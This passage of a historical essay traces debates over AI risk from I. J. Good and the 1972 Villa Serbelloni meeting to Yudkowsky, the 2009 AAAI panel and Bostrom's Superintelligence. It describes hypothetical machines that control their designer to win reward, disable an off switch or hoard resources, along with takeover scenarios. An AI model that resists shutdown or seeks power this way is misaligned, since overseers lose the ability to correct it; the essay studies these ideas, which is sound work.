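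The second step does not follow from the definition, because the definition compares the machine with individual people, and large teams design computers. A machine could be a better designer than any one engineer and still be worse than the thousands of engineers, with their laboratories and factories, who built it. Running many copies of the machine would narrow the gap, if there were enough hardware. As Chalmers notes, the ability to design intelligent systems may also not be closely tied to intelligence.

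Most of the weight rests on the third step. Suppose each machine can design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But suppose the gain halves every time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, which is an example Chalmers gives. Then the product

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

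never gets above about 1.21, and the explosion fizzles out roughly a fifth above where it began. (Both sums assume that someone can measure intelligence on a scale where percentages mean something, which is doubtful too.)

Even if the gains hold up, the growth in the fourth step might not be rapid. If each generation takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years, which gives people time to react. But if the machines also double in speed each time, the second generation takes one year, the third takes six months, and all 49 take less than four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this. A war might also interrupt it, or people might decide not to continue.

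In 1972 nobody could say which of these cases was realistic, because no machine was designing other machines, so nobody could measure the returns. Each step of Good's inference follows fairly easily from the one before, so the inference was not premature in the first section's sense. The doubtful part was its starting point, a machine that nobody had any idea how to build.

Good was also an odd source for a warning, because he held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine *early*. His predicted date also moved later. In 1959 he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

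In the autumn of 1972, ACM SIGART's *SIGART Newsletter Number 36* (1972), a bulletin for AI researchers, reported another of Good's forecasts: ultraintelligence would follow within five years of a program that could beat the world chess champion. The same page put the best chess program at a rating of about 1500, and Bobby Fischer at 2824. On the usual rating formula, the program could expect to score about one point in 2,000 games against Fischer. (IBM's Deep Blue did beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2002 there was no ultraintelligent machine.)

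### Ten men at Villa Serbelloni

Academics largely ignored Good's article, and Chalmers suspects they found it too speculative. One exception was Donald Michie of Edinburgh, who had become close friends with Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In August 1970 Michie began asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a conference on the social effects of AI. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives in New York and London to reconstruct what happened next.

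Michie told the foundation in April 1971 that he wanted to address "some very startling social repercussions". He had three threats in mind: unemployment, military dangers, and damage to people's view of their own intellect. He planned to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but by the time it opened on 11 June 1972, it was called "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". Powell points out that the new title moved attention from the researchers' duties to the consequences of their work, and that consequences can also be good.

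Five of the ten participants came from universities: Michie; John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford; Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London; and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse. Four worked in industry, at Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject, and Michie invited him as a "lay assessor". William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

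The reading was narrow as well. It included Good's article and a critical essay by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, but also two technical papers that did not mention society. Michie left out Wiener's 1960 article, although it was about exactly this subject.

He based much of his case for the meeting on an argument by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with him at Edinburgh and did not attend. Gregory argued that inventions often do harm in ways nobody has noticed. Horse-drawn buses, for example, led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where the residents fell ill. The argument gives good reason to worry about a new technology, but also to doubt that ten people meeting in a villa can list its effects in advance, so it gave some support to those who preferred to wait.

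They made a list all the same. Green's outline of the discussion, which Powell found among Michie's papers, includes these dangers:

- loss of control, because people cannot understand complex systems;
- loss of freedom, as people hand decisions over to machines;
- aids for political megalomaniacs;
- new ways for democratic governments to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens;
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence.

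The group also considered whether people might merge with computers to form "mixed societies", but could not agree whether that would be good or bad. They suggested that the state might monitor and control access to large databases to guard against megalomaniacs. They proposed more research on programs that could understand other programs to address loss of control.

Michie described the worry about control more fully in *Nature* the following February. He predicted that cities would come to rely on computer networks to run their telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police and banks. These networks would develop anyway through ordinary improvements in computing, and would later acquire some ability to plan and decide for themselves. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. The possible countermeasures he mentioned included auditing programs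 and teaching people how to use intelligent systems.

All ten signed a much milder statement. In it, they said that important social consequences of computing and automation were already visible, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree". They called for no action and, according to Powell, made no commitment to further work.

That reasoning fits some items on the list better than others. A machine more intelligent than its makers was a long way off in 1972. But city networks could become dangerous through careless use of ordinary computers, and someone could have started working out how to audit programs that summer. The signatories used the immaturity of machine intelligence as a reason to postpone the whole list, including the items that didn't depend on it.

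### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy made the clearest case for waiting in a letter to Michie on 21 April, seven weeks before the meeting, explaining the position he would take there. McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s and was running Stanford's AI laboratory.

McCarthy's letter has eleven numbered points, and it begins by granting most of what Good had claimed. McCarthy thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. He wrote that nobody knew whether this would take five years or five hundred, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made and researchers had most likely not even identified the fundamental problems. He also dismissed the idea of robots and people as equal partners, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. This argument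 reaches Good's conclusion with fewer assumptions, since it requires only faster hardware and not machines that design other machines.

McCarthy then gave his reasons for staying calm. Robots were unlikely to want freedom or power, because someone would have to go to the trouble of programming them with human motives. It would be easier and better to program computers to tell people how to achieve their goals within given constraints. People could devise adequate safeguards to ensure that they understood what they were doing when they took a computer's advice. With AI, they would understand the consequences of their policies much better than they already did. He thought the largest unknown was how full knowledge of the universe would affect human motivation.

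All of this assumed that researchers would first understand intelligence and then write programs based on that understanding. McCarthy advocated that approach and thought it the most likely to succeed. But he acknowledged that another approach was to build a system that improves itself without any human understanding the improvements, and he thought this might be dangerous without precautions. He wrote that a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button may find it easier to do this "by controlling him than by catering to his whims".

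McCarthy's example shows how a program might come to want to dominate someone, which Wiener had not explained. The machine's goal is to have someone press the button, and nobody programs it to want power. It gets some presses if it pleases the designer and as many as it likes if it controls the designer, so a machine that can do both and looks for whatever works best will choose control. The example also undermines McCarthy's assurance, four points earlier, that machines would seek power only if someone deliberately programmed them to.

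He did not follow this up. He wrote, correctly, that existing efforts of that kind were too primitive to be dangerous. The achievements Michie reported a few months later included a Stanford robot that could assemble a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws, working by feel without sight. Michie also considered inductive generalisation, the ability to draw general lessons from examples, the least understood part of intelligence.

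McCarthy concluded that policy on human-level AI could wait. Once people understood it well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the effects of different policies. They could also ask the machine, and he thought this should be one of their first questions. He expected the AI that was already possible to have social effects much like those of other advances in productivity, and smaller than those of the home computer terminal. He ended by saying that the people at the conference "may just waste each other's time."

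The point about home terminals was an excellent forecast. The argument for waiting is weaker because it relies on several assumptions that McCarthy didn't defend.

One is that understanding will come before capability. That is true by definition if people build AI in the way McCarthy preferred, since they can't write down what they don't understand. It is false of the self-improving system he had described a few lines earlier, which people could produce without knowing how it worked. So the argument for delay covers only the approach he already considered safe. (AI developed largely along the other path, by training.)

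Waiting also assumes that the warning will come in time. McCarthy allowed that human-level AI might be only five years away, and that it might require a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. Breakthroughs of that kind come without warning. If safeguards take longer than five years to develop, then by his own estimate there was some chance that it was already too late to wait. He may have thought the chance tiny, but he didn't say how small it was or how long he thought the safeguards would take.

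The proposal to ask the machine for advice assumes that its answer can be trusted. A machine that has learned to control its designer to get reward would be a very poor adviser on how much freedom to give such machines. McCarthy presumably meant a machine that only answers questions. But people would still need a way to tell which kind they had built before they took its advice, and they would need to develop it in the years before the machine arrives.

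McCarthy's position still has considerable merit. If researchers had not yet identified the fundamental problems, any detailed safety measure would have been a guess about an unknown machine. Many AI programs in 1972 searched through rules and logical statements that people had written by hand. Researchers later largely abandoned that approach for neural networks, as Powell notes, so technical safeguards designed for the old programs would probably have protected nobody. For such safeguards, *e*, defined in the first section as the share of the harm that early precautions prevent, was close to zero.

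Someone could still have studied the reward button problem, because it depends on the machine's goal and hardly at all on its internal workings. McCarthy had stated the problem in two sentences, and a graduate student could have taken it further on a blackboard.

### What other researchers thought

McCarthy's field was divided about the danger. Michie handed out a questionnaire about the future of machine intelligence on the first and last days at the villa, and sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field later answered the same questions. Michie published some of the results in *Nature*. One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who replied to it, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

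Nearly half of those who answered saw more than a negligible risk that machines would take over. Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect a technology to do good and still see a risk in it.

The poll is a rough measure, though. Michie did not report how many people skipped the takeover question, and those who thought it silly may have been the most likely to skip it, which would make the worried share look larger than it was. No one knows what respondents meant by "substantial", which could be 5 percent or 50. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, says that Michie's article gives very little information about its methods.

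The answers about timing help explain why so few people acted on their worries. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers and puts the median at 50 years, or 2022. That is longer than the 30 to 40 years most later surveys found. These researchers were also much more cautious than Good, who had once guessed 1978.

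Someone who expected human-level AI in 50 years could reasonably call the risk of a takeover substantial and still leave it to the next generation, but this was less reasonable for the quarter of the field who expected it by 1992. Because the experts disagreed by decades, a group deciding for everyone also had some reason to prepare for the shorter estimates, at least where preparing took few resources.

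### Whether "too early" was sincere

The researchers claimed it was too early to speculate about the social effects of their work, and then spent five days doing so, making forecasts and listing specific risks. Powell calls the claim disingenuous and attributes it to threats to their funding and a prior, partly political faith that their research would do good.

The threat to funding was real. Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's AI research, had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), he described the result as a lay person's view after two months of looking through the literature. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he praised work on factory automation and the use of computers in psychology and neurology but was dismissive of "pure" AI research. The council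 had given him a fairly strong hint about what it expected him to find. Jon Agar notes in *What is science for?* (2020) that many people have blamed the report for a dramatic slowdown in AI research.

Lighthill dated his abstract July 1972, a month after the meeting, but Michie had already expected trouble. In February he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". In 1971 Michie had planned a conference about threats. A year later its terms of reference also covered benefits, and Green's outline gave the two roughly equal space. Powell thinks the coming report influenced this change, which seems likely, because Michie had reason to mention the benefits of his laboratory's work when its funding was at risk.

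Fear for funding is a weaker explanation for the decision to wait. Michie had the most to lose, so one would expect him to have pressed hardest for waiting, but he was the one who wanted to go on. McCarthy, who argued most explicitly for waiting, worked in California, where the Science Research Council had no say. American funders were also becoming less generous towards basic research, so he may have felt some pressure too, but his letter does not read like an attempt to reassure a sponsor. He wrote that superhuman AI might be five years away and that one way of building it might be dangerous, and he admitted that AI was still a long way from being any help to scientists.

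There is also a problem with the phrase "too early to speculate". Powell takes it from a book by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy had refused to attend the meeting for that reason. Powell shows from the foundation's records that he did attend, so Boden's account is mistaken on at least one point. McCarthy's letter does not say that it is too early to speculate. It speculates freely, and says that *policy* can wait. There is nothing inconsistent about that. Anyone who says it is too early to act has to make some forecast about when the danger will come, so the forecasts made at the villa are not evidence of bad faith. (Balfour did wonder whether the time was right for such an exercise at all, but he was a banker with no AI research to protect.)

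McCarthy still held much the same view years after the Lighthill report. In *The Real Computer Revolution*, a talk to an IBM symposium, McCarthy (1980) said that human-level AI would be more revolutionary than any previous scientific development, but that he did not know enough about it to say anything sensible about its social effects. He thought almost everyone else knew even less. He named Michie as one of those who held conferences on "what if", and said he deplored the practice.

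This time he gave a reason that is not in the letter. If someone asked election candidates for their positions on artificial intelligence, he said, they would first say "huh?" and then have an underling write down whatever suited the party's doctrine. This might lead to a new law, "stupefying in its silliness", and computer scientists would spend all their time explaining why proposed regulations would do harm, like the biologists who worked on recombinant DNA.

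This is a better argument for deferral than any in the letter, because it rests on a harm that early action could do. A bad law passed in ignorance may be hard to repeal and may discredit better ones. The argument also shows that McCarthy had an interest in the outcome, since he didn't want officials interfering with his field. But it is an argument against asking politicians to act, which Michie's group had not done, and it is hardly a reason to stop a few researchers from working on the problem themselves.

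The evidence for insincerity is thin in McCarthy's case and mixed in Michie's. Powell acknowledges that more research is needed to establish how funding and conviction combined in each participant. The conviction is easier to document than the fear. Nearly all the countermeasures discussed at the villa were technical, and they tended to call for more AI research. The researchers seem to have sincerely believed that their own work was the best protection against its dangers. That belief also served their interests, and nobody at the meeting was responsible for challenging it.

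Michie spent several years trying to continue the discussion. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, though Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for it among the others. In *Nature* he described the list of topics as an early stage of a study that would take a number of years. He tried to arrange a second meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and invited a historian and Shirley Williams, a government minister, because his colleagues in AI had shown little interest. He could not find enough money or participants, and the meeting never took place.

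Waiting for better knowledge is reasonable if someone keeps watch and will say when to stop waiting. The signatories had not agreed on a date to revisit the question, or on anything a machine might do that would prompt them to. The question came to be neglected, though nobody had decided that it should be. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard their problem was, and Muehlhauser found few experts after about 1973 who discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

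## Warnings from outside the field and the AAAI panel, 2000 to 2012

The warning next drew wide attention in April 2000, more than two decades after Michie's plans for a second meeting fell through. It came from Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Karin (2000), in one of many replies, noted that he had also co-chaired a presidential advisory committee on information technology. Joy knew computers well, but he specialised in operating systems and programming languages rather than AI.

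### Bill Joy and the self-correcting society

Joy's essay in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", dealt with genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. Nuclear weapons take rare materials and large plants, but Joy feared that people could misuse these newer technologies with little more than knowledge, and that the products might copy themselves. He expected the computers of 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as those of 2000, based on 20 doublings at 18 months each. He thought that might be enough to build an intelligent robot, and that a robot species would then be only a small step away. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

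The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos went after the extrapolation. In excerpts that appear in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he objected that faster chips need not be smarter ones. It is the gap that Chalmers would find in Good's argument ten years later. Dertouzos disliked the remedy too. People can't agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, so he saw little hope of their judging in advance which inventions to forgo. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, thought the technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight. (Ray Kurzweil is the inventor and futurist whose optimism about intelligent machines had alarmed Joy in the first place.)

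John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and Paul Duguid, who studied society and culture at Berkeley, raised a broader objection. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision for considering technology without the people around it. Futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed the industry to a crawl. Genetically modified food had also seemed unstoppable in early 1999, and a year later its makers were struggling with boycotts. Brown and Duguid thought gloomy forecasts often help prevent what they foretell, and they counted those of Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells among such "self-unfulfilling prophecies".

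This argument works well for technologies that go wrong slowly or in one place. Chernobyl could turn people against reactors because nearly everybody survived it. Joy was worried about things that copy themselves, where the first accident may not stay local. Social correction also needs somebody to raise the alarm and somebody else to take it seriously. Brown and Duguid partly acknowledged this when they thanked Joy for warning of possible trouble ahead. They also complained that he had thought little about how to respond, which is odd because he had proposed relinquishment, a drastic response.

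They were blunter about robots, writing that such worries "appear premature". They argued that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. This was fair as a description of the robots of the day. They also accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. This objection comes close to Stent's criterion, because nobody in 2000 could list the steps from existing robots to a robot species.

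Brown and Duguid went too far when they said that artificial life would remain mostly a metaphor until it could enter a debate, sing in a choir or survive a committee meeting. Three weeks later the ILOVEYOU worm, a short program that could do none of these things, infected millions of computers by emailing copies of itself. But people contained it within days, as Brown and Duguid would have expected.

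### The Singularity Institute changes its mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most persistent of the new warners, started out trying to build the kind of AI he later warned about. He never attended college, and at 20 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The institute, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, states that its original goal was to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than people.

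The hurry came largely from fear of molecular nanotechnology. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes an essay, last updated in 1999, in which Yudkowsky guessed that this technology would arrive by 2010. He thought it virtually certain that someone would misuse it, perhaps destroying the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. By 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute began developing a programming language, Flare, for the purpose.

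Yudkowsky had already noticed that such a machine might not be benevolent. In 2001 the institute published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design for an AI with good intentions towards people. But he treated benevolence as one more part of the engineering and did not slow down for it. By his account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), that changed in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had managed to carry them out. He had argued carefully for going ahead without full knowledge. He now realised that a clever argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk, and that being more careful than one's rivals might not be enough.

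He decided to stop and admit that he did not know how to build the machine safely. He wrote that he lost standing as a result among people trying to build general AI, who respected those who had code or were at least ready to write some. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

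Yudkowsky was probably sincere, since he gave up his own project because he thought it dangerous. But he could still have been wrong, and he had already moved from one very confident view to nearly the opposite one. A reader of his 2008 post asked how far his past failures had lowered his confidence in what he now believed.

### The argument of 2008

Yudkowsky gave the warning an academic form in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He began by complaining that people conclude too early that they understand AI. They imagine it as a sort of person because the only minds they know are human. Human brains all share one design, but the range of possible minds is far wider, so a machine need not have human motives, whether kind or cruel.

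Samuel and McCarthy had found much the same premise reassuring, but Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion, that a powerful machine indifferent to people may use the matter they are made of, or depend on, for whatever its goal is. Later writers called the general pattern instrumental convergence, and McCarthy's reward button had been one instance of it.

Giving the machine the right goal is the next difficulty. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and bodies, and then value it. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful machine with that goal might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He also retold a story about a neural network that the US Army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network learned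 to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. It did well in the laboratory but no better than chance afterwards. The story is probably a legend, but the fault it illustrates is common in trained systems.

Yudkowsky also used an analogy from nuclear physics to explain how the speed of AI progress could change. In a reactor, each fission triggers on average *k* further fissions. Enrico Fermi's first pile ran at a *k* of 1.0006. Over 10,000 generations, that multiplies the reaction by about 400, while a *k* of 0.9994 shrinks it to about 1/400 of its starting size. If improvements to an AI trigger further improvements in the same way, progress may be slow for decades and then take off after a very small change, so slow progress is only weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

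This analogy works as a reply to complacency but not as evidence for an intelligence explosion, because physicists could measure *k* for uranium, while its counterpart for machines was as unknown as it had been in 1972. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI risk had no statistics and no confirmed model behind it, and thought this made the risk more worrying. Without either, no one could confidently call the risk negligible or disaster nearly certain.

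Two informed critics challenged Yudkowsky in 2008. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented that anyone who tried to make AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things and probably finish after somebody less careful. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky online late in the year, and their exchange fills most of a long book by the two of them. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement who find some deep insights and write an AI that can rewrite itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much computing power and accumulated knowledge this would take. Garfinkel judges that the following decade fit Hanson's view better, since progress came from enormous amounts of computing and data, but he adds that Hanson had praised Cyc, a hand-built store of common sense that now looks like a dead end.

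### What the AAAI panel concluded

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, convened a panel on AI's long-term future. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden, but not Joy or Yudkowsky. Nineteen members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

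The panel's terms of reference included responding to fears about loss of human control, and traced those fears to Good and to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) instead attributed these fears to lay people, futurists and science fiction. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". One of its three groups suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

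Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation, and AAAI lists no final report that might have given it. Their comments on the pace of research come closest. In 1975, biologists had just learned to alter genes and had suspended some experiments. AI, by contrast, had progressed gracefully. Its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing, and the sense of urgency came from non-experts.

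The panel still recommended a good deal of research, some of it close to what the warners wanted:

- ways to understand and verify the full range of behaviour of complex systems, so that they surprise people less;
- machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and hand control back to people smoothly;
- defences against malicious software that learns, which the panel wanted before anyone had seen such an attack.

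Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and an analysis of its possible forms, partly to find out how likely each one was. That fits awkwardly with a campaign to tell the public that the likelihood was low. People can reasonably doubt a vague claim before anyone has made it precise, but their doubt is then only an impression, and they should honestly tell the public that nobody has done the analysis. The campaign is also hard to reconcile with the panel's advice on malicious software, where the panel was willing to prepare for a danger before there was evidence of it, because the danger was easy to imagine and early work looked useful.

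So the interim report contains a refutation, since it calls the gravest outcomes unlikely, but outsiders could not check that claim. The chairs may have meant something milder. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled a mood of careful study without urgency, which is deferral. He wrote that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and had seemed alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Many had earlier given up on the neural networks behind this advance, which Selman admitted "was not anticipated". The disappointing pace of progress had been a fair reason for calm in 2009, but that reason held for only a few years.

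The panel did better than the ten men of 1972 in that somebody continued its work. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the study of that name to the panel. The study is meant to revisit these questions repeatedly for a century.

### The reasons individual researchers gave

The panel reported a collective attitude, but individual researchers' reasons are harder to find. In 2011 and 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed questions to AI researchers and posted their answers. He asked when machines would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, whether such a machine might rapidly improve itself far beyond that level, and how important it was to study the risks beforehand. He wrote to well-known people, people he found by searching and people his readers suggested. The replies therefore show what some researchers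 thought but give little indication of how many agreed with them.

Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, gave even odds of advanced AI by 2200. He still called research on the risks the key issue in the ethics of AI, and wrote that work on AI might have to stop unless there was a good case for going ahead. He was calm because he believed no project was near success. This was a respectable form of deferral because it depended on a condition that could change.

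Monica Anderson, who ran a small AI company, gave even odds of advanced AI by 2026 and put the chance of human extinction at 0.00 percent. She argued that the world is too complex for anyone to predict well, so every intelligence makes mistakes, and people can sooner or later unplug a machine that makes mistakes. She thought ten people with pitchforks and copies of the previous year's best AI would be enough. But a fallible opponent can still win, since humans make mistakes too and many species have still lost out to them. Her estimate of 0.00 percent is also surprising, given how hard she thought prediction was.

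Richard Loosemore, a lecturer at Wells College in New York State, expected human-level AI sooner still, with even odds by 2020. He thought rapid self-improvement would almost certainly follow if the builders used sensible methods. He considered safety research absolutely essential, but not difficult, because he believed a machine with unstable motives would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. This belief relied on a theory of intelligence that nobody had yet tested by building an intelligent machine.

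Korb thought the machine was probably two centuries off but wanted the research done first, while Anderson thought it might be 15 years away and saw little point in the research. Timing was therefore only part of the disagreement, and some critics would have rejected the warning whatever the date.

### What a fair reader could hold against the warners

A researcher who came across the Singularity Institute in 2009 had many reasons to dismiss it. Its founder had no degree. The institute had published *Creating Friendly AI* itself, and much of the work that followed appeared on blogs. Chalmers's 2010 paper was one of the few treatments of the intelligence explosion in an academic journal. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and people associated it with Kurzweil, who forecast something like utopia. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity,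 Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a journalist recalls that a 2008 interview went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a Kurzweil disciple. Peter Gacs, a computer scientist who answered Kruel's questions, likewise supposed that they were prompted by Kurzweil's books, which he had not read.

None of this addresses any step of the argument. Whether a misspecified goal is dangerous doesn't depend on whether the person warning about it is a dropout or a professor. Lack of peer review is a little different, because it means that few specialists had looked for errors. That is a reason to have less confidence in the argument, and also a reason for some specialists to check it.

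People were still arguing about Yudkowsky's failed forecasts in 2022, after he had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel cited the nanotechnology date and the plan to build an AI by about 2010 as evidence that Yudkowsky was habitually and dramatically overconfident. He acknowledged that his own examples were cherry-picked and that Yudkowsky had been about 20 at the time of the first. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that people who never make large claims have no failures to point to, and that in a new subject a mixed record is "the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but valued him for seeing which questions mattered.

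Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's estimates. He stood by the nanotechnology example because few 20-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and found an organisation to deal with it. He added that the first person to reach an idea may have done so by concluding more than the evidence supported at the time.

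The two were largely answering different questions. Originality matters for pursuit, that is, for deciding what to investigate, and Yudkowsky had plenty of it. But anyone who needs a probability should consider his record, which gives good reason to discount his numbers. That doesn't justify dismissing his warning, since Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, and called that extremely high. By the rough calculation in the first section, a risk of that size can justify a good deal of precaution if the precautions work.

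A wrong date for nanotechnology does not affect the argument about goals, and in 2009 the date had not yet passed. The error matters more where the argument relied on the same judgment. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky described how an AI might work out protein folding, order custom DNA by email and soon have its own molecular machines. A reader who knew that he had already overestimated how close such machines were could fairly discount that scenario. The reader could also discount the basement team, since Yudkowsky had once expected his own small team to succeed. Legg's complaint about the missing design and the unmeasured *k* count against the argument regardless of who makes it.

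The panel's eminence should be treated the same way. Agreement among leading researchers was evidence, and a layman in 2009 had good reason to give it more weight than the word of Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist. But it was evidence about the researchers rather than their argument, and anyone who wanted to weigh that argument against Yudkowsky's would have needed to see it.

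## The dispute over Superintelligence, 2014 to 2016

In 2014 Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom was much harder to dismiss as an amateur than those who had given the warning before him. The book became a bestseller, and the technology billionaires Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Bostrom's argument owed much to Good and Yudkowsky, but he set it out step by step, so a critic could now say which step was wrong. The critics who made the news mostly answered a cruder warning, that AI was about to turn evil.

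### Bostrom's premises

By a superintelligence Bostrom meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. His case for danger comes down to four premises:

1. A machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. Whatever its final goal, a capable machine will usually have reason to gain resources, keep its goal as it is and stop people from shutting it down.
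3. The first superintelligent machine may be so far ahead of everything else that nobody can correct it.
4. People depend on resources that the machine could use for something else.

Such a machine may well therefore destroy humanity as a side effect, unless its builders have managed to give it a goal that leaves room for people. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the book's argument premise by premise. In Betz's wording, the book concludes that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, not that it is certain or will happen by a particular date.

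Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already defended the claim about final goals, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a machine can use that skill for any end. Someone who thinks a fully rational being would discover moral truths and act on them can still accept this, because a machine might plan superbly without being fully rational. But the thesis only concerns what is possible. Bostrom noted that giving a machine a chosen goal may still be hard, and he thought it would be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with anything like human values.

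Instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in early 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom agreed with the idea but disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, yet nearly everybody files one because not filing would interfere with their other goals.

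Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It will run for 100 days, except that there is an even chance that people will switch it off after 10. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55

days of calculation. If it can spend one day disabling the switch, it gets 99. Nobody has given it a wish to survive or a grudge against people, and disabling the switch still comes out far ahead. A modest goal doesn't necessarily help. Bostrom imagined a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it might go on acquiring resources in order to check and recheck that there really were 32, since each check makes success slightly more probable and costs it nothing that it values.

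Bostrom listed several exceptions. A machine might change its own goal so that others could trust its promises, and expansion might not be worthwhile for a machine with equally powerful rivals. The argument about pi also applies only to a machine that plans ahead, knows about the switch and has a goal that extends into the future. A program that labels photographs doesn't meet these conditions, so it has no use for power.

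To argue that one machine might pull far ahead, Bostrom used a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows is the effort that goes into improving it, *O*, divided by the difficulty of improving it, *R*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

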